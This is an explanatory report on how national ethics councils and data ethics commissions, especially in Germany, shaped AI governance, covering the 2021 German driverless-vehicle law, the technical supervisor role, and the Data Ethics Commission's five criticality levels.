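# National ethics councils and data ethics commissions as sources of AI governance

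## What these bodies are and how their influence can be traced

National ethics councils and data ethics commissions are groups of experts who advise governments on the ethics of science and technology. A national ethics council is a standing body that issues non-binding opinions, which are formal reports that set out its reasoning and recommendations. A data ethics commission advises a government on data and algorithms, often for a fixed period. The oldest councils began by advising on medicine and biology, and France founded the first in 1983. Since the late 2010s, governments have also asked such bodies how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). The main cases come from Germany, France, Denmark, the United Kingdom, Singapore and China.

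People disagree about whether this kind of advice matters. In *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, a legal and political analysis of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, Ruschemeier and Bareis accept that ethical proposals can become the basis for legislation, but think that non-binding principles are easily watered down and "often lack teeth". They mainly criticise international principles, such as those of the OECD, which they say the technology industry has largely ignored. A national body is much closer to a legislature, and politicians often choose its members and sometimes its questions, so the criticism may not apply to it.

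### Four kinds of body

The German Ethics Council is a standing council with its own statute. Under the Ethics Council Act (German Ethics Council, 2007, English translation), the President of the Bundestag (the federal parliament) appoints 26 members, half proposed by the Bundestag and half by the government. Members serve four-year terms, renewable once, and may not belong to any federal or state legislature or government. The council can choose its own subjects, and the Bundestag or the government can also request an opinion. The Act gives particular mention to the life sciences, but the mandate extends to ethical, social and legal questions arising from research and development in general, so it can cover AI.

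The council's opinions have no legal force. It must send each one to the Bundestag and the government "for their information" before publication, but the Act does not require either to reply. Members who disagree with an opinion can publish their dissent inside it. The Act also makes members independent in their work, though party politics still affects who gets a seat. In June 2024 the Bundestag voted down the far-right AfD's nominee, leaving the council with 25 members, according to the German Ethics Council (2024). The German Ethics Council (2025) reported that when a theologian resigned the following year, the Christian Democratic group nominated a Protestant military bishop as the successor.

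Germany's Data Ethics Commission was a temporary body, and the government had more control over it than over a standing council. The governing parties promised it in their coalition agreement, and the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission* page lists the 16 people whom the federal government appointed on 18 July 2018. The government also wrote the key questions and, according to the commission's opinion, grouped them around three topics: algorithm-based decision-making, AI and data. The Interior and Justice ministries ran the secretariat and hosted the monthly closed meetings. Within those limits the commission wrote its report independently, with a deadline in autumn 2019. Its recommendations were not binding either. But unlike a standing council that picks its own topic, it was advising a government that had asked for suggestions for possible legislation, and its recommendations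 went to ministries that draft bills.

Some advisory bodies are units inside government, such as Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which belonged to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019) described it as an advisory body "led by an independent board of experts", but the board's terms of reference (CDEI, 2021) described a more limited role. The Secretary of State appointed the chair and members, the board had no basis in statute, and its job was to "support" a work programme that officials ran. It advised on which projects should come first but did not have final sign-off on publications. Disputes between the board and officials went to a senior civil servant and then, if necessary, to the Secretary of State. Because the board was not statutory, closing it in September 2023 took no act of Parliament.

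Some Chinese ethics bodies do more than advise, because they have a role in mandatory ethics review. Under the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued jointly with nine other state bodies, a university, hospital or company whose AI research touches sensitive areas must set up its own review committee of at least seven people. The committee reviews researchers' applications and, by a two-thirds majority of those present, can approve a project, require changes or refuse it. It can later suspend or terminate work it has approved. In April 2026 ten government departments issued a version specific to AI. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that controllability is one of the points reviewers must examine under this version. For some projects, such as highly autonomous decision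 systems in settings where people could get hurt, the organisation must also obtain a second review by outside experts. According to China Electronics News, the committee, or a review centre acting for it, then makes the final decision based on the experts' findings.

China also has a national science and technology ethics commission, which works on the rules and leaves individual projects to the committees. According to the official notice accompanying the National Health Commission's *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023), the ethics review rules for life-science and medical research on humans, the ethics commission examined and passed the text before four government bodies issued it. None of the European bodies described above has a comparable formal role in rule-making.

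### Human dignity and the object formula

Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, opens with the sentence "Human dignity shall be inviolable" and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Parliament can restrict most other basic rights if it has a good enough reason and goes no further than necessary, but no benefit can justify a measure that a court finds to violate dignity. Legal argument about dignity is therefore about what counts as a violation. Article 79 also protects the principle from constitutional amendment.

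German lawyers usually use the object formula to define violations of dignity. The constitutional scholar Günter Dürig developed it in the 1950s from Kant's principle that one must never use a person merely as a means. In Dürig's version, the state violates dignity when it degrades an actual human being to an object, a mere means, or a replaceable quantity.

The Federal Constitutional Court adopted the formula and applied it most famously in 2006. A statute had allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The court struck down this power because killing the passengers and crew to save people on the ground would treat them as mere objects of a rescue operation, even though they would probably have died anyway. It reasoned differently about a plane carrying only the attackers, because shooting it down would hold them to the consequences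 of their own choices and so treat them as responsible people.

In a 1970 judgment on secret surveillance, the same court conceded that people are quite often objects of social conditions and of the law itself, and that the formula can only indicate a direction. The test is whether the treatment puts in question a person's standing as a subject. This leaves much open for software. A tax office that uses a program to pick returns for closer review is handling people as data points, but hardly anyone would call that a breach of Article 1. A court that let a program fix prison sentences, with no judge hearing the defendant, would be a much stronger candidate. Most of the systems that ethics bodies worry about fall somewhere between those two. Because dignity is absolute, it fits most naturally with outright bans. A rule that lets a system operate under conditions usually needs a further argument,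 such as one about fairness or safety.

### Three meanings of human control

Human control is the requirement that people can direct, correct or stop a system and answer for its results. This covers at least three arrangements, and ethics bodies and laws do not always specify which one.

In one approach, a person makes the decision in each case. Software may recommend whether to give an applicant a loan, for example, but a person decides. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 tends toward this approach. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

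Another arrangement is supervision with power to intervene, in which the system acts on its own while a person watches it and can override it or switch it off. This suits cases where decisions are too fast or too numerous for a person to make each one. Human oversight, the legal form of human control in the AI Act (Article 14), is mainly of this kind.

The last is responsibility after the fact. Even if nobody could have stepped in at the moment of harm, an identifiable person or company has to explain what happened, correct it and pay for it. Logs, rights of appeal and liability rules serve this purpose.

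A system can satisfy one of these and fail the others. A clerk who signs off several hundred software recommendations a day formally makes every decision but may actually decide very little, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers call this automation bias. Ruschemeier and Bareis cite experimental work in which users trusted a system's suggestions too much even when they knew that the system was biased. Supervision is also vulnerable to automation bias, and it requires a supervisor with enough time and authority to stop the system. Responsibility after the fact is less vulnerable, but it can fall on the wrong person, such as an operator who is blamed for a system they had no real means of steering.

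### The AI Act and its current timetable

Most of the European advice can be compared with the AI Act to see whether it became law. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are legal but carry heavy duties. Limited-risk systems mainly carry transparency duties, and the Act sets no rules for the rest.

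The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, in a separate chapter. These models can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. The Council and the Parliament added it during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025).

In November 2025, before the Act's main duties had started, the Commission proposed amending it. The Parliament approved the final text in June 2026, and its press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes the risk-based approach as intact. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the new law was signed on 8 July, published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once it had confirmed that technical standards and other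 aids were ready, or by a set date at the latest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets fixed dates instead. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The new law also softens a duty on companies to train their staff in AI and adds the ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

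| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
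| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The duty of human oversight is one of the high-risk rules, so in December 2026 it is binding law that no company yet has to follow. In the comparison of the cases, uptake means that a recommendation appears in binding law. It therefore includes provisions like this one, even though they have not changed anyone's conduct through enforcement.

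### Tests of influence

Uptake is fairly easy to establish by comparing the recommendation with the statute, but it is much harder to show influence, meaning that lawmakers would have written something else without the advice. Four kinds of evidence are relevant to influence.

Explicit citation by lawmakers is the most direct evidence of a council's influence. If the official reasons for a bill name an opinion and adopt its argument, the drafters at least knew of it, though they may have already chosen the policy and cited the opinion only to justify it. The lack of a citation is even weaker evidence that a council had no influence, because drafters borrow without acknowledgement, and those writing a European law that rests on 27 national debates have little reason to name one country's council.

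Timing can rule out influence but can't establish it. Germany's Data Ethics Commission delivered its opinion in October 2019, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so it could have shaped the Act at any stage. The German Ethics Council published its opinion on AI in March 2023, so it could have influenced only the later amendments.

Ideas could have travelled between institutions through people who worked in both. Paul Nemitz sat on the Data Ethics Commission while he was a principal adviser at the European Commission, which later drafted the AI Act. This makes a connection plausible, but establishing one would require evidence of what Nemitz did with the ideas. Some people have also served on both the Data Ethics Commission and the German Ethics Council, so the two bodies should not be treated as fully independent sources when they agree. Christiane Woopen, a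 deputy chair of the first German Ethics Council, later became co-spokesperson of the Data Ethics Commission. Judith Simon also served on the commission and became a deputy chair of the council in November 2024 (German Ethics Council, 2024).

Matching text is the most tempting evidence of influence and the easiest to read too much into. The preamble to the 2026 amendments justifies the new ban partly by the victims' human dignity, and German ethics bodies had been writing about AI and human dignity for years. But the European Union's lawmakers cite a nearer source, Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which human dignity is inviolable and "must be respected and protected". That wording closely follows the German Basic Law, and Roman Herzog, a former president of the German constitutional court, chaired the convention that drafted the Charter. A German ethics council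 and a European legislator can therefore write nearly the same sentence without having read each other, because they start from related constitutional texts. Matching language about human control is also easy to read too much into, because human control was already a staple of international AI principles by 2019.

A feature shared by a council's report and a later text is stronger evidence of influence when it is unlikely to have arisen independently in both. Dignity and fairness are useless for this purpose because both texts could have taken them from a constitution. An unusual term, a particular numerical threshold, or an odd way of dividing up the field, such as the Data Ethics Commission's five levels of criticality, would be better evidence.

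## Germany's ethics commission on automated driving and the 2021 driving law

The Data Ethics Commission had a predecessor that dealt only with cars. Alexander Dobrindt, then the federal transport minister, appointed an ethics commission on automated and connected driving in July 2016. It started work that September under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Traffic Technology Today reported that it had 14 members, including lawyers, engineers, philosophers and theologians. Industry also had seats, according to Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance*.

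The commission published 20 rules on 20 June 2017. The next day, an amendment to the Road Traffic Act took effect, allowing cars to drive themselves as long as a driver takes over when prompted, which engineers call Level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. The business ethicist Christoph Lütge, a commission member, wrote in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that there had been few cases, if any, of a broad ethics code coming before the regulation itself. Germany's code was only partly such a case, because it came too late to shape the Level 3 amendment. It did come four years before the law on Level 4, where a vehicle needs no driver within certain limits. By then the cabinet had committed itself to the rules in an action plan of 23 August 2017, described in Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

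### The rules on unavoidable accidents

Most of the 20 rules concern matters other than choosing victims. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held that the state should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and that responsibility moves from the driver to manufacturers, operators and the authorities that set the rules. Other rules cover hacking, control over vehicle data, self-learning software and clear handovers between person and machine. In a rule that echoes the object formula, the commission thought a legal duty to use fully automated vehicles would be questionable if it reduced people to mere elements of a network.

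Rules 7 to 9 cover unavoidable accidents. Under rule 7, human life comes first, and engineers must program vehicles "to accept damage to animals or property" if this prevents injury to people. For example, a car should drive into a parked van if that lets it avoid a pedestrian.

Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims, which means weighing deaths by number so that saving two people justifies killing one. People who create traffic risks may not sacrifice those who have no part in them. But the rule also says that general programming to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable, which at first seems like a form of offsetting.

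In rule 8, the commission explained why it did not want to settle every case in advance. German criminal law separates whether an act was wrong from whether the person deserves blame for it. A driver who swerves and kills one person to save several has acted unlawfully, but a court may later find that, in the panic of the moment, the driver was not to blame. That judgment depends on hindsight and on the particular circumstances, and the commission saw no way to turn it into instructions for a machine. It suggested instead that an independent public agency collect the lessons of real accidents.

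### The hijacked aircraft and the number of victims

The ban on offsetting comes from the constitutional tradition behind the court's 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft. Di Fabio belonged to the court's other senate and did not take part. The judgment struck down section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act, which had allowed the defence minister to order such aircraft shot down. The judges rejected several arguments that would also be tempting to apply to automated cars.

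One argument for allowing such a plane to be shot down was that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The judges replied that the protection of a life does not depend on how long it is likely to last, and that people on the ground can rarely be sure what is happening on board. They dismissed as an unrealistic fiction the argument that anyone who boards a plane accepts the risk of being shot down. They also rejected the claim that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because thinking of them that way already treated them as part of a thing. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but only by means that respect the dignity of everyone else. The court left open whether a minister or pilot who shot down the plane anyway would be guilty of a crime.

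In an interview with Just Auto, a commission member argued that "an important ethical difference" allowed the commission to accept software that keeps the number of injured people low. The aircraft contains real, identifiable people, and nobody may decide to bring about their deaths, whereas the programmer of a car reduces casualties in general without knowing who the victims will be.

Suppose that a car must hit either one person or a group of two, and that a given pedestrian is equally likely to be any of the three. The pedestrian's chance of being hit is one in three if cars always hit the smaller group, and one in two if they choose between the groups at random. A pedestrian who does not know in advance where they will be standing, including the one who later turns out to be alone, is therefore better off with cars that minimise the number of victims. The commission approved such programming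 only on the condition that it lowers every road user's risk equally.

That condition is harder to meet than it looks. Somebody who always walks alone will always be the smaller group, so the same programming raises their chance of being hit from one in two to certainty. The contrast with the aircraft is also less sharp than the interview suggests. The Aviation Security Act was itself a general rule, which parliament passed without knowing who would be on board, and it too might have lowered the average citizen's risk of dying in an attack. The remaining difference is that an official must decide, at that moment, to kill the particular people on the plane. Nobody makes such a decision when a car crashes, although engineers decided earlier how the car would respond and an authority approved the result.

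The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others. It left open the case in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them will survive. Choosing the course in which the fewest people die seemed reasonable to the commission in that case, but its members could not fully agree and recommended further study.

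### What the 2021 Act took over

The Act on Autonomous Driving, which became law in July 2021, added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. It allows Level 4 vehicles to run without a driver in operating areas that a state authority has approved. The vehicle also needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt), and must have the equipment listed in section 1e to get one.

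That equipment includes an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as a person or a fence, it must consider their importance, "with the protection of human life having the highest priority". If human lives are at risk whatever the vehicle does, the system must not weight them further by personal characteristics ("anhand persönlicher Merkmale").

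| Question | Commission's rules (2017) | Section 1e (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Life or property | Life first | Life first |
| Age, sex, physical or mental condition | No distinction allowed | No weighting by personal characteristics |
| Offsetting victims | Forbidden | No provision |
| Fewer people injured | General programming may be justifiable | General duty to avoid and reduce harm |
| People with no part in the traffic risk | Nobody may sacrifice them | No provision |

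The first two rows have direct evidence of influence. In the official reasons for the bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021), the federal government wrote that the provision was meant to take account of the ethics commission's essential finding, and it cited recommendation 7 by number. It also gave the same examples of personal characteristics as the commission, namely age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. The government derived the limits from the constitutional guarantees of dignity and life as well, so it might have reached a similar rule without the commission. Still, legislative records rarely offer stronger evidence of influence than an explicit citation and a matching list.

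The government considered a detailed rule for individual dilemmas unworkable because any list of cases would have gaps, and preferred an abstract rule that sets a framework for programming. This is close to the commission's own view in rule 8, so some of the Act's omissions follow the commission's advice. But this reasoning does not explain why the Act lacks a ban on offsetting victims. Such a ban is as abstract as a ban on weighing personal characteristics, and parliament could have enacted it without listing cases.

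### One person or two

Two people might step out in front of a driverless shuttle bus on a narrow street, too close for it to stop. The bus could avoid them only by steering onto the pavement, where one person is standing.

The commission's rules forbid the shuttle from steering into the person on the pavement, who has no part in the danger, to save the two people in the road. The ages of the three people make no difference.

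If all three people are in the road, two on the left and one on the right, with no gap between them and no time to stop, the shuttle will hit one side or the other, and none of the three is an uninvolved bystander. The commission could not settle this case. Most of its members' reasoning about general programming favours hitting the one, but the ban on offsetting makes it hard to write that as an instruction.

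Section 1e does not distinguish between these two situations. Its priority for life over other interests does not settle the choice, because lives are at risk on both sides. Its ban on weighing personal characteristics rules out choosing by age but not by number, because the size of a group is not a characteristic of anyone in it. The remaining rule is the general duty to reduce harm. Read literally, this duty supports hitting one person rather than two in both situations, although the commission rejected that choice in the version with the pavement.

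A court would probably read the section less literally, since it would have to interpret it in line with the Basic Law. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, think it plausible that the Act follows "a Kantian perspective" and rules out offsetting, given the views of the commission and the Constitutional Court. But they want a clear statement, because developers have to program something in the meantime. Even software that has no special instruction for such cases, and just brakes and stays in its lane, will produce one outcome rather than the other.

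They find the Act less detailed on unavoidable accidents than the commission's code. They also note that the Act does not define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone crossing legally. The government's examples give some guidance, since they all concern what a person is like rather than what a person has done. On that reading, breaking a traffic rule would not count as a personal characteristic, and the ban would not protect the jaywalker. The commission seems unlikely to have wanted this result.

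Kriebitz and colleagues argue firmly that public authorities should fill the gaps, because companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide such questions. Lütge, one of the three, helped write the code they compare with the Act, so they are not neutral judges between the two texts, but anyone can check their main observation by reading both.

They also treat the Act as a "proof of concept" for a few operators in a few places, so they do not consider the dilemmas urgent yet. A more frequent problem, which they take from other researchers, is how a vehicle distributes risk in ordinary driving. A shuttle passing between a cyclist and a lorry has to choose its distance from each, and giving the cyclist more room moves the shuttle's passengers closer to the lorry. Vehicles make choices like this on every trip, while a true dilemma may almost never happen. Section 1e covers these everyday choices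 only through its general duty to avoid harm.

They think the Act also leaves transparency unresolved. To trust these vehicles, the public needs to know how safely they behave, but published technical detail can also help attackers. The Act requires manufacturers to protect vehicles against hacking and gives authorities access to operating data. It largely leaves companies to decide how much to tell everyone else.

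### The technical supervisor

Because the vehicles have no driver on board, the legislators created the role of technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht) to preserve human control. Section 1d defines the supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres. The supervisor normally works from a control centre. International law was one reason for the role, because the government concluded that driverless vehicles are compatible with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic if a person inside or outside the vehicle can switch the system off.

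The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle all the time. For example, if a broken-down van blocks the lane on a road with a solid centre line, the vehicle may not cross the line by itself. It stops safely, proposes a way round the van and sends data about the situation. The supervisor assesses the proposal and can approve it, and the vehicle then carries out the manoeuvre on its own. Under section 1f, the supervisor must also deactivate the driving function at once when the vehicle signals the need, assess the vehicle's reports about its own condition, and contact the passengers after an emergency stop. One person may supervise several vehicles as long as they can still perform these duties for each.

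The vehicle must not carry out a supervisor's order for a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must instead stop in the safest place possible. It must also do this if it loses its radio connection. It must, however, switch off whenever ordered to. In the government's draft, only the supervisor could give this order. The enacted version also lets passengers give it, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

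This is a limited form of the supervision with power to intervene that the AI Act later required for high-risk systems. The supervisor mostly reacts to signals from the vehicle, so they may never learn of a fault that the vehicle fails to detect. They also cannot help in the case of the shuttle and the three pedestrians. The German federal government stated that the vehicle must handle sudden disturbances on its own, and a remote operator could hardly decide in the second or so available. In the accidents that most occupied the commission, human control consists of programming the vehicle beforehand and assigning responsibility afterwards.

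The Act is fairly thorough in assigning responsibility. The vehicle's keeper, usually a company, is liable for damage regardless of fault, up to 10 million euros for personal injury, which is double the usual limit. Supervisors are liable if they negligently breach their duties, and the keeper must take out insurance for them too. The keeper must also store data about interventions, accidents and near misses. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these data and pass them on in non-personal form for accident research. This partly fulfils the commission's idea of a public body that learns from accidents, although the same authority also approves the vehicles.

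### The law in practice by 2026

The implementing ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (2022) took effect on 1 July 2022 and gave companies the detailed rules they needed to apply for permits. In response to an April 2026 request from the parliament's research service, the Federal Motor Transport Authority said that no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit. The accident rule in section 1e is binding law, but nearly five years after its adoption it therefore did not yet govern any vehicle in regular service.

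The authority had approved about 250 vehicles for trials of Level 3 or Level 4 functions, and about 15 projects were running driverless buses and shuttles in public transport. Trials involve more human control than the Act requires for normal operation. Under the government's bill, a technical supervisor must be on site and constantly monitor an autonomous test vehicle. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz both aimed to start robotaxi services for business customers in 2026.

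Level 3 cars have been legal since 2017. Mercedes-Benz and BMW each obtained approval for a Level 3 function and sold it as an extra for around 6,000 euros. In early 2026 both announced that they were dropping it because of high costs and low demand.

The dilemma rules do not seem to be holding Level 4 back. In the studies and company statements that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reviewed, the main complaint was the lack of common international rules, without which manufacturers cannot sell enough vehicles to cover their costs. EU law, for example, limits each Level 4 approval to 1,500 vehicles a year.

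Some companies consider the qualifications required of the technical supervisor too high, and the car-parts maker Continental wants simpler monitoring duties. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom asks legislators to let companies, as well as natural persons, serve as technical supervisors, with clearly assigned roles inside the organisation. It argues that this would make larger fleets practical. The government considered this option in 2021 but ruled it out because it feared that an institution's internal organisation could interfere with the supervisor's duties. Under Bitkom's proposal, a person would presumably still sit at the console, but the company would have the legal duty to stop the vehicle, and after an accident it could be harder to establish which person should have acted.

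## What Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed in 2019

The federal government appointed the Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 to consider data, algorithms and AI in every part of society, a much broader subject than the single kind of machine the transport ministry's commission had dealt with. The governing parties wanted a framework within a year. The commission began work on 4 September 2018, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior, and handed its opinion to the government on 23 October 2019. The opinion has 240 pages and 75 recommendations, 35 on data and 40 on algorithmic systems.

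### Members and working method

Thirteen of the 16 members sat as individuals. The other three represented institutions and could send substitutes: the Federation of German Industries (BDI), the Federation of German Consumer Organisations and the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection. The data protection seat belonged to whoever held the office of commissioner. Kelber (2019) recalled in the lecture *Alle meine Daten* that he joined in January 2019, when he became federal commissioner.

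Marit Hansen, a computer scientist and data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, was also a member and described the commission's work in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), an article for the journal FIfF-Kommunikation. Few members had thorough training in ethics. Lawyers were the largest group, which Hansen thought suited the task, and far fewer members worked with information technology. Members from different disciplines used the same words for different things, and the one-year deadline left them little time to sort this out.

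Hansen recalled that members agreed quickly on abstract principles but needed much more discussion of the details, so they worked through concrete scenarios. They adopted all the recommendations by consensus. That gives the recommendations some weight, because the heads of the industry and consumer federations both agreed to them. Consensus may also explain why the members so often asked lawmakers only to consider a measure.

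Two members, Christiane Woopen and Judith Simon, linked the commission to the German Ethics Council. The commission's member list of October 2019 shows no seat on the council for anyone, but it gives only a few posts per person, so it does not rule out an overlap at the time. Woopen also chaired the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, and hers is the only entry that names a European ethics body. Her co-spokesperson, the civil law professor Christiane Wendehorst, was president of the European Law Institute.

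### Dignity, self-determination and the need for law

The commission started from seven principles: human dignity, self-determination, privacy, security, democracy, justice and solidarity, and sustainability. It believed that digital technology had created situations in which people must weigh the values in the Basic Law and the EU Charter again, though the values themselves had not changed.

The commission held that human dignity presupposes the unconditional value of every human being, and that it forbids total digital monitoring of a person and humiliation through deception, manipulation or exclusion. The German text uses the word *Totalvermessung* (total measurement), which suggests reducing a person to a complete set of data as well as watching them. This idea is close to the object formula in German constitutional law, which forbids treating a person as a mere object.

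The point about deception and manipulation is harder to fit into that tradition, because if every manipulative website violated human dignity, no benefit could justify any of them and lawmakers would have to ban them all. The commission did not go that far. It listed manipulative and addictive designs among the "ethically indefensible" uses of data and asked for better enforcement of existing law, along with blacklists of unfair contract terms and business practices.

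Self-determination, which the commission called a fundamental expression of freedom, matters more for the recommendations on data. It includes informational self-determination, the German constitutional right on which data protection rests, but the commission also wanted people to have a say over non-personal data that their devices generate. It rejected ownership of data, which it expected to create new problems without solving the existing ones. Instead, it proposed that everyone who helps produce data, such as the driver and the manufacturer of a networked car, should have specific rights, for example to access the data or stop a harmful use. The extent of these rights would depend on each party's contribution and interests, the balance of power between the parties, and the public interest.

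The commission insisted that ethical principles cannot replace regulation, mainly because the elected legislature has to make the central decisions where fundamental rights are seriously at stake. A company that writes its own ethics code makes those decisions itself and can later change them. The commission also thought that people need binding rules before they can trust that ethical principles will guide the digital transformation. It therefore largely shared Ruschemeier and Bareis's worry about unenforceable principles, although its own opinion was also non-binding.

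The commission wanted legislation to work alongside technical standards, industry codes and the design of the technology itself. It did not want to turn all of ethics into law, because overly detailed statutes could slow German companies down.

### Why the commission did not regulate only AI

The government had asked about AI and algorithm-based decisions as separate topics. The commission treated them together because it saw AI as one variant of an algorithmic system, with much the same ethical and legal problems as the others. In a later presentation, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, Wendehorst added that arguing over the definition of AI is not useful. The consequences may depend more on the existence of an algorithmic system than on how people created its algorithms. Applicants whom a housing office rejects using a points table are no better off if an official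 typed in the points than if a neural network learned them from old files.

The commission also wanted assessors to consider the whole sociotechnical system, including the people who develop and use the algorithm, rather than the algorithm alone. Hansen gives the example of a spam filter. Most people don't understand how theirs works, but they can still use it safely if it moves suspicious emails to a folder that they check from time to time.

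The commission distinguished three types of decision by how much is left to a person:

- In an algorithm-based decision, a person decides, wholly or partly on the basis of information from an algorithmic calculation. A loan officer might read a credit score along with the applicant's payslips and bank statements.
- In an algorithm-driven decision, a person still decides, but the system's output restricts their actual ability to do so. The loan officer might need a manager's permission to depart from the score, and so almost never does.
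- In an algorithm-determined decision, the consequences follow automatically. The bank's website refuses the loan and no employee looks at the application.

The category of algorithm-driven decisions accounts for automation bias, which a simple division into human and automated decisions would miss. A bank, for example, might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee confirm each refusal. The commission thought that systems that only inform or steer a person can affect people almost as much as fully automated ones, and it wanted safeguards for those cases too. It also wanted to replace Article 22's prohibition with more flexible, risk-based rules. A company would then keep its duties even if an employee signed off on each decision, and a system would not automatically be illegal because it lacked this step.

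### How criticality works

Criticality is the commission's measure of a system's potential for harm. It combines how severe the harm could be with how likely it is.

To judge severity, an assessor considers which rights are at stake, how badly individuals could suffer, how many people the system affects and how much harm it could do in total. Non-material harm counts too, as does harm to society, which can be greater than the sum of the harm to individuals. For example, a program that distorts the news before an election may harm society while doing very little to any one reader.

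To judge the likelihood of harm, the assessor considers the algorithm's role in the decision, how complex the decision is, what effects it has and whether anyone can reverse them. Reversibility matters here because an error that somebody corrects in time may never do any harm. Severity and likelihood can both depend on who operates the system. The commission mentioned the state and companies with market power, which people often cannot avoid dealing with.

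The commission gave no formula for combining these factors. It asked lawmakers to develop a single set of criteria for all algorithmic systems. As a first step, it suggested five levels, with measures that build from one level to the next.

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special rules, only the quality requirements for any product |
| 2 | Some | Labelling, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisory authorities, checks after the system is in use |
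| 3 | Regular or significant | Also licensing or other checks before use |
| 4 | Serious | Also publication of the factors, their weights, the data and the decision model; continuous supervision through a live interface |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

A live interface would let an authority observe a system continuously instead of waiting for documents after something has gone wrong. The commission was cautious about the stricter measures, writing that licensing "may be justified" at Level 3 and that a live interface "may be required" at Level 4.

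The commission's example for Level 1 was the algorithm in a drinks machine, an example that Bitkom (2020) singled out in a critical response. The commission placed online prices that follow supply and demand, but aren't tailored to individual customers, just above the threshold for regulation because they could conceal discrimination. It also proposed that operators at every level must label a machine if people could mistake it for a human in a way that matters ethically.

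### A benefits score as an example

Suppose a benefits office uses software to score claimants for possible fraud. This example, including its numbers and classification, does not come from the commission.

Of 20,000 people who claim housing benefit, 200 are cheating. The software flags 160 of the cheats (80%) and 990 of the 19,800 honest claimants (5%). About 86% of the 1,150 people it flags have therefore done nothing wrong.

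The possible harm is severe, because people who lose the benefit may be unable to pay their rent, and the errors may fall mostly on one group. How likely the harm is depends on what the office does with the score, even when the software is the same. If a caseworker phones the claimant while payments continue, the call resolves most errors. The decision is algorithm-based, and Level 2 may be enough. If the caseworker has five minutes per file and must justify every departure from the score, the decision is algorithm-driven. Wrongful refusals will happen regularly, so Level 3 fits better. If payments stop automatically, the decision is algorithm-determined, and some claimants could lose their homes before anyone hears their appeal, which points to Level 4.

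Even at Level 2, the office would have to publish a risk assessment. The commission wanted such assessments to include error rates, overall and for particular groups, so the public could learn about the 5% error rate and whether it was higher for, say, single parents. At Level 3, the office might also need a licence to start. At Level 4, it might have to publish the factors in the score and their weights, which could help cheats avoid detection. A ban under Level 5 would become plausible if the office recorded everything claimants do online and at home, because this would be close to the total monitoring that the commission considered incompatible with dignity.

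The commission saw enormous potential for automation in benefits offices and wanted the law to allow more administrative decisions to be fully automated, with safeguards for citizens. But it regarded any use of algorithms by public authorities as particularly sensitive. Authorities must generally still give reasons for each decision, which may rule out very complex systems. The commission would allow algorithms to perform only peripheral tasks in lawmaking and the courts. Where a machine enforces the law automatically, a person should generally be able to override it in a specific case.

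### A European regulation and a German centre of competence

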